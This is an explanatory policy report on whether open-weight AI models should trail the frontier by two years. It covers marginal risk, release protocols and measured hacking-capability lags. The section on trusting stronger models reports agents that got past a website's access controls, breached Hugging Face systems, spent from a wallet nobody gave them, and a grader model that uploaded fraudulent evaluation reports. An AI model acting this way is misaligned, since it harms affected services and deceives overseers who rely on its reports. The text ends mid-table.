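# Open-weight AI models and the offence-defence balance: is it safe to release models two years behind the frontier?

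## What are open-weight models, and what is the offence-defence balance?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run on their own computers and alter. Its weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output, so anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through an app or a programming interface that the developer controls.

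People in AI policy have argued for years over whether developers should publish the weights of highly capable models. Publication spreads a useful technology cheaply, but some of the people it reaches will want to break into computers or build weapons. One proposed compromise is to publish a model's weights only when it is about two years behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models at the time. The people who protect computers and public health would then have a preparation window in which to work with a capability before it appears in open-weight models.

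Open-weight models already trail closed ones, though nobody planned the delay. The lag is the time between the first closed model reaching a level of capability and the first open-weight model reaching it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at four to seven months for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

### What a developer gives up on release

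"Open-weight" and "open source" mean different things, though the press often uses them interchangeably. Open-source software comes with everything needed to rebuild it and a licence that lets people do almost anything with it. Most published models lack at least one of these. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum of openness. Nobody outside the company can use the most closed models. Outsiders can query the next group, and customers can also fine-tune the group after that (train them further on their own examples) without getting the weights. Open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 4 are more open, because people can download them, but they come without the training code or data and under a restrictive licence. The few models at the fully open end have public weights, data and code, all free of restrictions.

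Releasing the weights is the step that matters for misuse. Training data and code help other scientists reproduce a model and study where its flaws came from, but people can use or modify the model without them. Licences also do little to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work, which Meta's licence forbade.

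Open weights have several benefits. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and open weights let people without that much money build on the result, for instance by adapting a model to a minority language. A clinic can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone. Researchers can study the model's internal workings. AISI notes that users also get a dependable base that no provider can change or switch off.

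That permanence is also the main risk. Requests to a closed model pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban accounts, add safeguards for every user at once and, if things go badly enough, withdraw the model. A developer that releases the weights permanently loses these controls and cannot make anyone install a safer version. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers cannot, by default, see how people use a published model. A cloud company that hosts the model might agree to help with monitoring, but nobody outside sees what happens on a private machine. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most open models are posted, can delete a listing. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stops many casual misusers, but people who already have copies can keep using them and share them directly.

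Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one of the few safeguards that remain in place when its weights are released, but someone who has the weights can often undo it with little effort through further training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because the risk crosses borders and no country can recall released weights.

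In a staged release, selected users get a model first and the public gets it later. A developer who finds something alarming can still stop the release until the public has the model.

Closed models carry risks too. Thieves can steal their weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025. Users can also write prompts that get around the safeguards. Monitoring is difficult in security work because, as Kapoor and colleagues explain, a request to find flaws in software looks much the same whether it comes from an honest engineer or an attacker. The developer of a closed model still has the chance to notice misuse and respond, but how much this helps depends on how well the developer does it.

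### Who gains from a tool that both sides can use

Finding software flaws is a dual-use capability, meaning it can serve both defence and attack. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) gives the example of automated penetration testing, in which an AI system attacks a network to discover its weak points. The results can help a defender repair those weak points or an attacker exploit them.

The offence-defence balance describes whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. It is the amount of harm attackers can do, given each side's spending and tools. The term comes from military studies, where it refers to how much each side has to invest to win (Murphy and Stone, 2025, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*). The balance can shift as both sides invest more, even if their tools stay the same.

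The offence-defence balance is a separate question from whether total harm rises and who suffers it, and the three can have different answers. Suppose a flaw-finding tool becomes available to a bank, a small hospital and a criminal group. The bank runs it every night and repairs what it finds. The hospital has one overstretched technician, who never gets round to using it. Meanwhile, four more criminal groups that previously lacked the skill begin carrying out attacks, each spending as much as the original group. The numbers below are invented.

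| | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 5 |
| Attempts on the bank | 10 | 50 |
| Break-ins at the bank | 2 | 1 |
| Attempts on the hospital | 10 | 50 |
| Break-ins at the hospital | 4 | 20 |
| Total break-ins | 6 | 21 |
| Break-ins per group | 6 | 4.2 |

A group that spends the same amount as before now manages 4.2 break-ins instead of 6, so the balance has moved towards defence. But total harm has more than tripled because more people are attacking. The hospital bears the whole increase, while the bank is safer than before. The claims that the tool "favours defenders" and that it is a disaster for hospitals could both be right.

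Murphy and Stone think the real economy looks much like this. They separate "leading-edge" organisations, such as the big technology companies, which treat security as a condition of staying in business, from "trailing-edge" ones, which run old software, have few security staff and install fixes late. Many trailing-edge organisations have got by because skilled attackers are scarce and had better uses for their time. AI makes attacks cheaper and lets less skilled people attempt them, so this protection is weakening. It is doubtful that these organisations will use the defensive tools available to them, though people arguing about the balance tend to assume that defenders will.

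People disagree even on the narrow question of which side a tool favours. Those who expect attackers to gain usually argue that an attacker needs only one working flaw while a defender has to close them all, that repairs are slow, and that a failed attack is easy to retry. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested this in contests where AI agents guard their own machines while breaking into others'. When a defence counted only if it also kept the machine's services running, the difference between the success rates of attack and defence was not statistically significant. This is decent evidence that an attacker's advantage is not inevitable. But every defender in these contests had a capable agent, so the result is weak evidence about a hospital that has none.

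### What tips the balance

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. It focuses on research papers, but most of its reasoning also applies to model weights.

The effect of releasing a model's weights depends partly on whether attackers would get the same capability anyway. A spy agency that already finds its own software flaws gains little from a public tool. Other attackers also gain little if they have a good substitute, such as a rival developer's release, a stolen model, or a copy made by distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). If substitutes are plentiful, withholding one set of weights achieves little. Similarly, a release helps defenders less if they already have what it would give them.

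Another factor is the ability to absorb and apply what is published. Attackers can't use a paper on a new kind of attack if they don't understand it, and a company can't act on a warning if it has nobody to read it. Together with the previous factor, this suggests that publication most helps attackers of middling skill, who can use the knowledge but couldn't have produced it. Releasing weights probably widens that group much more than publishing a paper does, because the model does much of the skilled work itself. Weights help unskilled defenders in the same way, provided those defenders use them.

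The remaining factors concern the defence. Publication can bring in more people to look for a solution, provided those people exist and have the resources. A solution also has to be possible, and it has to reach everyone who needs it at a price they can pay. Shevlane and Dafoe compare fields that differ widely in these respects. A programmer can often repair a software flaw in days and copy the repair to a million machines for almost nothing, though users still have to install it. The time between a fix becoming visible and its installation is called the patch gap. If someone publishes a way to defeat a common type of mechanical lock, a locksmith has to visit every door. A vaccine against a new virus may take a long time to develop, people then have to be vaccinated, and some viruses have no vaccine. Knowing how a nuclear weapon works does very little to help a city protect itself.

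Much of the optimism about openness in AI comes from computer security, where publishing flaws has often led to their repair. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, but they warn against assuming the same of AI research, which affects many fields besides software.

### Marginal risk, and what to measure it against

Marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools, has since become the standard way of judging open-weight releases. Kapoor and colleagues argued that the debate should centre on marginal risk because a frightening demonstration proves little by itself. A model that explains something dangerous about a virus has added nothing if Wikipedia explains it equally well.

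Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the defences that exist without them. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models increase the risk, estimates how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and the assumptions behind the assessment. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six had not shown on their own that open models add risk, though this did not make them wrong.

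Kapoor and colleagues found that open models posed a considerable marginal risk in the creation of fake sexual images of real people, since anyone could adapt an open image model to a particular victim, run it on a phone and avoid the guardrails that closed services impose. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automatically finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools for the job, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models.

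That last judgement dates from February 2024 and rested on a stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the offence-defence balance. Analysts can no longer take this for granted, because in April 2026 AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began, in two closed models. The method still works reasonably well, since it requires analysts to write down such assumptions, but they need to redo the 2024 judgement.

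The choice of baseline is a more serious difficulty. "Beyond what people could already do" might mean what they could do before modern AI, or what they can do with the most dangerous model already on the market. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, found that developers don't consistently say which they mean. The choice matters because a baseline that includes the latest models rises with every release. If each new model adds a tenth to the risk left by the one before, the risk more than doubles after eight releases. The total can therefore become unacceptable even though each developer truthfully reports a small increase.

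Comparison with rivals has the same weakness. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, write that an aviation company would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes the result, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Shevlane and Dafoe had anticipated the problem and did not accept "someone else will publish it" as a reason to publish. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects outright the practice of approving an open-weight release by comparing it with the previous open-weight model.

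Marginal risk is still a useful measure. If a capability really is available everywhere, withholding one more copy protects nobody and disadvantages its honest users. But the objection shows that marginal risk has to be used alongside a second, fixed measure. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) proposes first deciding how much total risk is tolerable, then judging each addition against that level.

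*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends only light-touch measures for open-weight releases well below the closed frontier, arguing that they add little risk, although it concedes that a comparison made on release day can't settle how much harm follows later. But the closed frontier is an odd baseline for measuring added risk. Developers can monitor people who use a closed model and ban them, so its capabilities are not yet available to criminals in the way that a downloaded file is. Distance from the frontier is also a relative measure, so a model can be far behind the best and still be dangerous.

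## What is the argument for releasing models two years late?

The argument for a two-year delay is that it gives defenders time to use stronger models to block the attacks that an older model would make possible. If they do, those attacks should mostly fail by the time criminals can download the older model.

In *Thoughts on open source AI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Sam Marks imagined a world in which the best open model is always two years behind the best closed one. People use the closed model throughout the economy, partly to detect attacks, and the open model isn't capable enough to do serious harm without the closed model detecting it. Marks argued that open models would not cause a catastrophe in this world, as long as people could trust the closed one. The actual lag was roughly two years at the time. Meta's LLaMA-2 was slightly worse than OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had come out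 20 months earlier.

Marks thought a common argument for banning open-weight models wrongly judged a future release against today's world. The argument is that some level of capability would be catastrophic in everyone's hands, that somebody will eventually publish a model at that level, and that governments should therefore forbid publication. But by the time anyone can publish such a model, stronger closed models will probably exist, along with defences that people have built with them.

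Others soon proposed similar delays. In early 2024 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that advocates of publishing everything had not convincingly explained how to stop bad actors from repurposing the models. In July the AI researcher Richard Ngo credited Marks with the idea and wrote, in *Twitter thread on open-source AI* (2024), that open source would ideally lag "a year or two behind the frontier". Ngo thought this was already happening and saw no need to impose it. If open models seemed likely to catch up, Ngo would require a waiting period in which defenders could use a new model, perhaps through its developer's interface, before its weights were released. In August Hassabis suggested, in Google DeepMind's *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis* (2024), that developers might publish only models about a year behind the frontier.

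Hassabis has since made a proposal with a much shorter timetable. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first voluntarily submit their frontier models for safety testing up to 30 days before release, and passing the tests might later become compulsory. A month may be long enough to test a model, but it gives a country little time to prepare for it.

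### Six premises

The argument for a two-year delay depends on six premises.

1. Every capable developer keeps to the lag. If one publishes sooner, attackers use that model and everyone else's waiting achieves little. The present lag is nowhere near two years: Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December 2026.
2. People can trust the stronger models. If they can't, defenders may be giving an unreliable system access to the very networks they want to protect.
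3. Defenders put the stronger models to work. If developers keep those models to themselves, or nobody pays for the defensive work, two years pass and nothing has changed.
4. The defences reach everyone whom attackers can reach. If they stop at the large companies, the release harms the hospitals and small firms that missed out.
5. Each dangerous capability has a defence that people can build in time. If one has no such defence, the delay postpones the harm without preventing it.
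6. The old model does not become more dangerous after release. If new software or further training makes it stronger, people have prepared for a weaker model than the one they face.

The argument needs all six premises to be true, so it can be weak even if each one is plausible. If each had a 90% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all six were true would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The real figure might be higher, because the premises are probably positively correlated to some extent. For example, a developer that can't trust its best model is unlikely to offer it to defenders, so premises 2 and 3 could easily both be false.

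Most of the premises can also be partly true. If defences reach 80% of hospitals, the delay has done some good. The argument needs premise 5 to be more completely true, because one catastrophic capability with no remedy could outweigh everything else. A commenter on Marks's essay thought such cases would become more common as models approached general intelligence, because people could use the models for so many things.

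### How Marks's protocol would work

Marks also proposed a procedure for deciding when a developer may publish a model. It draws on responsible disclosure, the way computer security researchers handle the flaws they find. If researchers publish a flaw immediately, criminals can use it, but if they keep it secret, it stays unfixed until a criminal finds it. The usual compromise is to tell the people who can fix the flaw, give them a deadline, and publish afterwards.

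Marks's example is SHA-1, a once widely used method of computing a short fingerprint of a file. When Google found a way to defeat it, the company announced the discovery without enough detail for others to reproduce the attack immediately. It gave everyone 90 days to stop using SHA-1 before it published the details. The deadline gave affected organisations a reason to hurry, and the details helped honest researchers look for other flaws.

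A developer that wanted to publish a model's weights would go through four steps.

1. Evaluate. Testers look for significant new harms that the release would make possible. They need at least the tools that future users will have, so they can train the model further, attach other software to it and consult the best closed model. Marks suggests asking the closed model for a comprehensive list of plans for taking over the world, then training the candidate to carry out steps in those plans. Testers might find that it can write deceptive emails as well as a human expert and tailor them to far more victims.
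2. Disclose. The testers report what they find to the government, an independent monitor or the people at risk.
3. Harden. The developer works with others until society can withstand everyone having the model. Against the deceptive emails, this might mean a free and very reliable detector. If the model could help someone make a new pathogen, governments might close the companies that sell synthetic DNA without checking their customers' orders, or force them to screen orders with the closed model.
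4. Release. The developer publishes the weights once somebody certifies that the defences are in place. If it publishes earlier, the authorities treat it as a bad actor and might hold it liable for the damage.

Marks did not settle who would do the testing or the certifying, and put question marks in place of their names.

Two examples show how different the protocol's results could be. Marks thought LLaMA-2 probably made no significant new harm possible, so its developer could skip the hardening and publish. One experiment suggested otherwise, because a version with extra virology training had given people at a hackathon useful instructions for obtaining a dangerous influenza virus. But nobody knew how much worse they would have done with only the internet, so the experiment had not established any marginal risk. The other example is a fanciful model that discovers how to turn rocks and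 air into a black hole. If there is no defence against that, the developer can never publish the model.

The essay is the source of the two-year idea, but its protocol sets no date. Google could give the world 90 days to abandon SHA-1, but Marks would not let an AI developer set a deadline. The developer would have to wait until a defence was built, even if that took ten years. This removes the pressure that makes responsible disclosure work, since a DNA company that dislikes the cost of screening could delay indefinitely without penalty. Marks saw this problem and suggested that governments fine companies that delay.

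Marks endorsed the proposal only about 50%, mainly because the testers might miss something. Millions of users would have the same closed model to help them as the testers, and would try far more things. A new closed model released a few months after the open one might also prove dangerous in combination with it. Commenters added that better methods for further training a model, or for connecting it to other software, could have the same effect. One put the chance of such a sudden jump at perhaps 1–5%, but doubted that it would threaten humanity's survival.

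Another commenter objected that the protocol would amount to a ban, even for models far behind the frontier. Nobody could ever show that a release was harmless, because the list of possible harms is endless, especially when testers can combine the model with every other tool. Thousands of people publish modified models, but only companies as large as Meta could afford the tests. Nobody would build the defences or sign the certificate, because nobody would gain by doing so.

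A reply in the same discussion addressed the burden on small developers by limiting the protocol to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The complaint about endless harms is harder to answer. Marks asked for evidence about *significant* new harms, not proof that a model is harmless, but someone still has to decide when to stop looking. The point about incentives seems the strongest of the three, because the protocol would stall even if everyone agreed about the danger.

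Marks accepted that the protocol might turn into a ban, because it was reasonable to guess that within a few years the best models could cause major catastrophes if released, and that nobody would be able to build the defences in time. But if advocates of open source are right that dangerous capabilities are further off, the protocol would require little more than testing a model before publishing it. Marks saw this as an advantage, because people who disagree about the future could accept the same rule, and evidence about particular models would determine how strict it was.

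### A date, a distance or a test

"Two years behind the frontier" can describe two rules. Under a fixed delay, developers may publish a model two years after the frontier first reached its level of capability. Under a fixed gap, they may publish a model only when the best closed model is a certain distance ahead in capability, however long that takes. The two rules allow the same releases only while the frontier advances at a steady rate. Marks's protocol is a third rule, a readiness test that depends on the state of the defences.

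As an invented example, suppose the frontier gains 10 points a year on some index of capability, so a fixed gap of 20 points corresponds to two years. The table shows when an open-weight model could be released if the frontier's rate of progress then changed.

| | Fixed delay of two years | Fixed gap of 20 points | Readiness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier keeps gaining 10 points a year | After 2 years, 20 points behind | After 2 years, 20 points behind | When defences are in place |
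| Frontier speeds up to 20 points a year | After 2 years, 40 points behind | After 1 year, 20 points behind | When defences are in place |
| Frontier stops | After 2 years, level with the frontier | Not until the frontier moves again | When defences are in place |
| No defence is possible | After 2 years | Once the gap reaches 20 points | Never |

A fixed capability gap guarantees defenders a better tool than attackers have, but it gives them the least time to use it when progress is fastest. This is a serious weakness if training staff or replacing old equipment is the slow part of defence. A fixed delay guarantees defenders that time, but they may have no better tool at the end of it if the frontier has stalled. Faster progress also brings more new dangers within the same two years, and people have to prepare for all of them.

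Ngo agreed with much of Marks's reasoning but wanted the waiting period to have a fixed length, fearing that bureaucracy and special interests would otherwise prolong it. A commenter on Marks's essay feared that models would instead be released too early. People who badly want to publish would persuade themselves that four years is enough for some plan to protect the public from engineered diseases, and after four years they would push for release even though the plan was nowhere near finished.

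Both fears are reasonable, and which matters more depends on the capability. A fixed date suits ordinary software flaws, because someone can nearly always write a fix and the deadline pushes them to do it, but it works badly where a defence may not exist. A readiness test has the advantage of checking premises 4 and 5 instead of assuming them, but it needs a competent judge whom neither the developers nor the companies at risk can capture. None of the three rules does much about a developer that ignores it.

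### Using the time

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner reached a similar idea in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), which argues against trying to keep dangerous AI out of bad hands forever. Her starting point is that training the best model of the day costs more each year, but the cost of matching any particular level of performance falls quickly. For example, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price.

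This matters because the misuse of AI depends on a fixed level of capability. A model good enough to help a novice attack a power grid stays good enough after the frontier has moved on. Governments can watch the few companies that train the largest models, but a permanent restriction on that fixed level would eventually cover small firms and people with a powerful computer at home. Toner compares this to a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium, until the authorities had to inspect anyone with enough soil. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, but they still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

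Toner therefore treats the delay as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back open versions of a new capability for a while, which Toner supports. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier, so a buffer can begin before the capability reaches the frontier. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer for biology had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

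Toner's proposal relies on AI less than Marks's does. Some people argue that defenders can simply use the newest model against attacks that use the previous one. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases, but also wants stockpiles of protective equipment, better monitoring for disease outbreaks, training for the companies that run essential services, and plans for recovering from a large cyberattack. None of these requires a trustworthy AI model, so a delay could still be useful for such work even if premise 2 were false.

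Bernardi and colleagues distinguish changing what AI systems can do, or who can get them, from adapting the rest of society to systems already in circulation. Adaptation can make harmful use harder, stop an attack from succeeding, or limit the damage if it succeeds. If terrorists wanted to use AI to attack a power grid, for instance, police cooperation across borders might deter some of them, better software might block others, and hospitals with backup generators could keep working through a blackout.

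Limiting the damage relaxes premise 5 a little, since a town that can restore its power within hours doesn't need to stop every intrusion. Limiting the damage helps much less with a contagious disease that has already spread.

Bernardi and colleagues also recommend that developers use staged release to give society time to adapt, and that governments encourage developers to provide their best systems for defence while other models lag. This is close to the two-year argument, although they don't specify a two-year delay. They are cautious about how quickly this would work, because society needs to identify a risk, choose a response, put it into practice and then check whether it helped. Society took decades to act on smoking after the harm was widely understood.

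Toner also cautions that the buffer may be too short if AI advances fast enough to bring several new dangers at once, or if essential services prove very hard to secure. A new technique might make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

### Can defenders trust the stronger model?

Marks assumed that the best closed model was well behaved, and advised anyone who expected closed models to cause the first catastrophe to work on that problem instead. This is a fair way to isolate the risk from open models, but a policy that relies on closed models for protection must also consider whether they are well behaved. Marks did worry briefly that a subtly untrustworthy model might be a bad choice for testing and monitoring other models, perhaps because the models would cooperate with each other.

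Incidents at OpenAI gave people more reason to worry in 2026. In July, the company disclosed that its agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had breached parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure during an internal evaluation (Fortune, 2026). By mid-October, its list of incidents involving misbehaving agents had grown to 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

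In one case, a government website blocked an OpenAI model's request for data on hospital beds. The model got round the access controls and downloaded 24 years of records. Its written reasoning had several times raised the question of whether this was ethical. A second model grading the work did not consistently treat the behaviour as a problem. In another case, a model that needed money to complete a task found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and made a payment from it.

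On 6 October, a model that OpenAI was using as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its evaluation findings. This is the most troubling case for Marks's protocol, because Marks wanted closed models to do much the same job, helping testers decide which open models were safe.

OpenAI was also slow to notice. The four cases it added that week all dated from June, but it had learned of three of them only in August or September. If a model guarding a network misbehaved in the same way, its owner might not find out for two or three months, about as long as the entire lag Raschka measured.

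Some evidence points the other way. The independent evaluator METR catalogues similar cases, many from early 2026, in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In 25 of them the agent both went beyond its task and acted deceptively. None of these agents effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if it had been in place. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations, and it has cut models off from the live internet during both. The cases above also arose in OpenAI's own training and testing, and we can't work out how often agents misbehave from a count of 19 without knowing how many times they behaved well.

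Monitoring may be getting harder, though. One of the main methods is to read the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. Fortune reported that OpenAI's evaluations of its new model, Astra, had found a substantial decline in how much this reasoning could reveal about potential misbehaviour. Defenders also have little basis for comparing models, since OpenAI said in a statement published by Engadget that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI called structured, evidence-based arguments for a model's safety an aspiration, and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation would be difficult.

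How much defenders need to trust a model depends on what they use it for. If it finds a software flaw and suggests a repair, an engineer can reproduce the flaw and test the repair. Even an untrustworthy model can do this work usefully if people confine it and check the results. It is much harder to check a model that watches a whole network for intruders, because nobody sees the attacks it misses. Marks's thought experiment involves this kind of monitoring across the economy, and the record from 2026 does not justify that much trust.

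Doubts about closed models could also shrink the lag. One commenter on Marks's essay feared that progress on the best closed model might stall, or its developer might pause, because of worries about whether it would do what people intended, while open models kept improving. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) how new safeguards would affect the speed of its work after the Hugging Face breach. Three months later, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought some of their companies' models might be too dangerous to release. Defenders such as hospitals gain little from a model that is never released, so the lead that matters to them is the gap between open-weight models and the best model they can use.

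## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models were between two and ten months behind the best closed ones, according to measurements from 2026. The range is wide mostly because researchers used different tests and calculated the lag in different ways.

### How to measure the lag

Researchers measure the gap by giving an open-weight model a set of tests, finding the first closed model that scored at least as well, and counting the time between the two releases.

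Raschka calculated the lag behind closed models for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that score, on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days.

Raschka's other figure for this model, 93 days, is the time from 1 September to the day of the analysis, 3 December. It measures how old the best open-weight capability is today, and it grows daily until somebody publishes a better model. For Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, the two figures are almost the same (175 and 177 days) because Amazon released it two days before the analysis.

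On 3 December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nobody can yet measure this gap as a time lag, because no open-weight model has closed it. Defenders want to know when today's best capabilities will become public, but the record contains only gaps that have already closed. If open-weight developers found some capability unusually hard to copy, it would be missing from the record until one of them succeeded.

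### From two years to a few months

Two years was once a reasonable estimate of the lag. Marks compared LLaMA-2 with GPT-3.5 in 2023 and found a gap of 20 months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, reached a similar figure in a letter to the US government. MIRI (2024) noted that Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from December 2023, seemed to match GPT-3.5, which it dated to March 2022. It concluded, "at least naively", that open-weight models lagged by about two years, and that open-weight models similar to the closed models of early 2024 might be available by early 2026.

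Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of the time. The early estimates of the gap were unreliable because each relied on a single pair of models. MIRI's starting date was also debatable. Most people first encountered GPT-3.5 when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and counting from then would cut MIRI's estimate to about a year.

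Epoch AI has since measured the lag with an index that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the closed frontier since January. For each day of that period, it took the best open-weight model available and measured the time back to the latest date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. Because scores on the index are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations.

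That rule is generous, since a model can pass it even if it is probably worse. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The gap in points supports this longer lag. It averaged 8 points in early 2026, and Epoch found that the frontier had been gaining 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

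The rise in the estimated lag from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind. Four months is well inside the earlier confidence interval, and the newer method also counts days when open-weight developers had released nothing new.

### The lag in hacking

A general index combines mathematics, science and programming, most of which have little to do with how dangerous a model is. Among dangerous capabilities, researchers have measured the lag most directly for hacking.

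AISI used two kinds of test for its July 2026 estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag. The first was 70 short tasks in skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws, breaking codes, and working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. The hardest eight usually need an expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

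The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, puts the gap to Opus 4.6 at 4.3 months. Results were similar at every level of difficulty, though eight expert tasks are too few to draw firm conclusions about the hardest work.

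AISI's second test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and a planned 32-step attack route. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, before stalling around step 11.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it tested models on far fewer networks than short tasks. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The network had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results are a poor guide to how the models would perform against a well-defended company.

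AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the lag in hacking had shortened. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking. Its tests included capture-the-flag contests, in which a competitor breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

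*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* estimated that GLM-5, an open-weight model Z.ai released in February, was 5.7 months behind the best closed model. It measured the length of hacking task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024, so an open-weight model with GLM-5's lag can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can.

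Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows it far behind the best closed models, though it doesn't give the lag in months. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

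The same assessment tested models on 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The testers gave each model a flaw and its fix, and asked it to build the most powerful attack it could. The highest level of success was an attack that could run any code on the victim's machine. The best closed models reached this level for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 reached it for none.

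Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. The headline of Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) placed it close to American AI. Epoch's hacking index, published in October, was less favourable. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 matched the score of the closed frontier six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this as a comparison with the closed models of six to seven months before October. If Epoch did count back from October, the lag when GLM-5.3 was announced was closer to four or five months, in line with AISI's results.

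AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps in hacking ability it saw in April in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It answered that question on 8 December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which found that Moonshot's newest model matched Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security, though neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot had offered its model through its own service in October and published the weights in November, so the lag was four to five months.

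AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while openly available models had become better at hacking, so a steady lag does not mean that the level of danger is steady.

### Why the figures differ

The measured gap between open-weight models and the frontier depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, is an example. CAISI (2026) compared its own results for the model with those DeepSeek published, and AISI tested the model on hacking.

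| Test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
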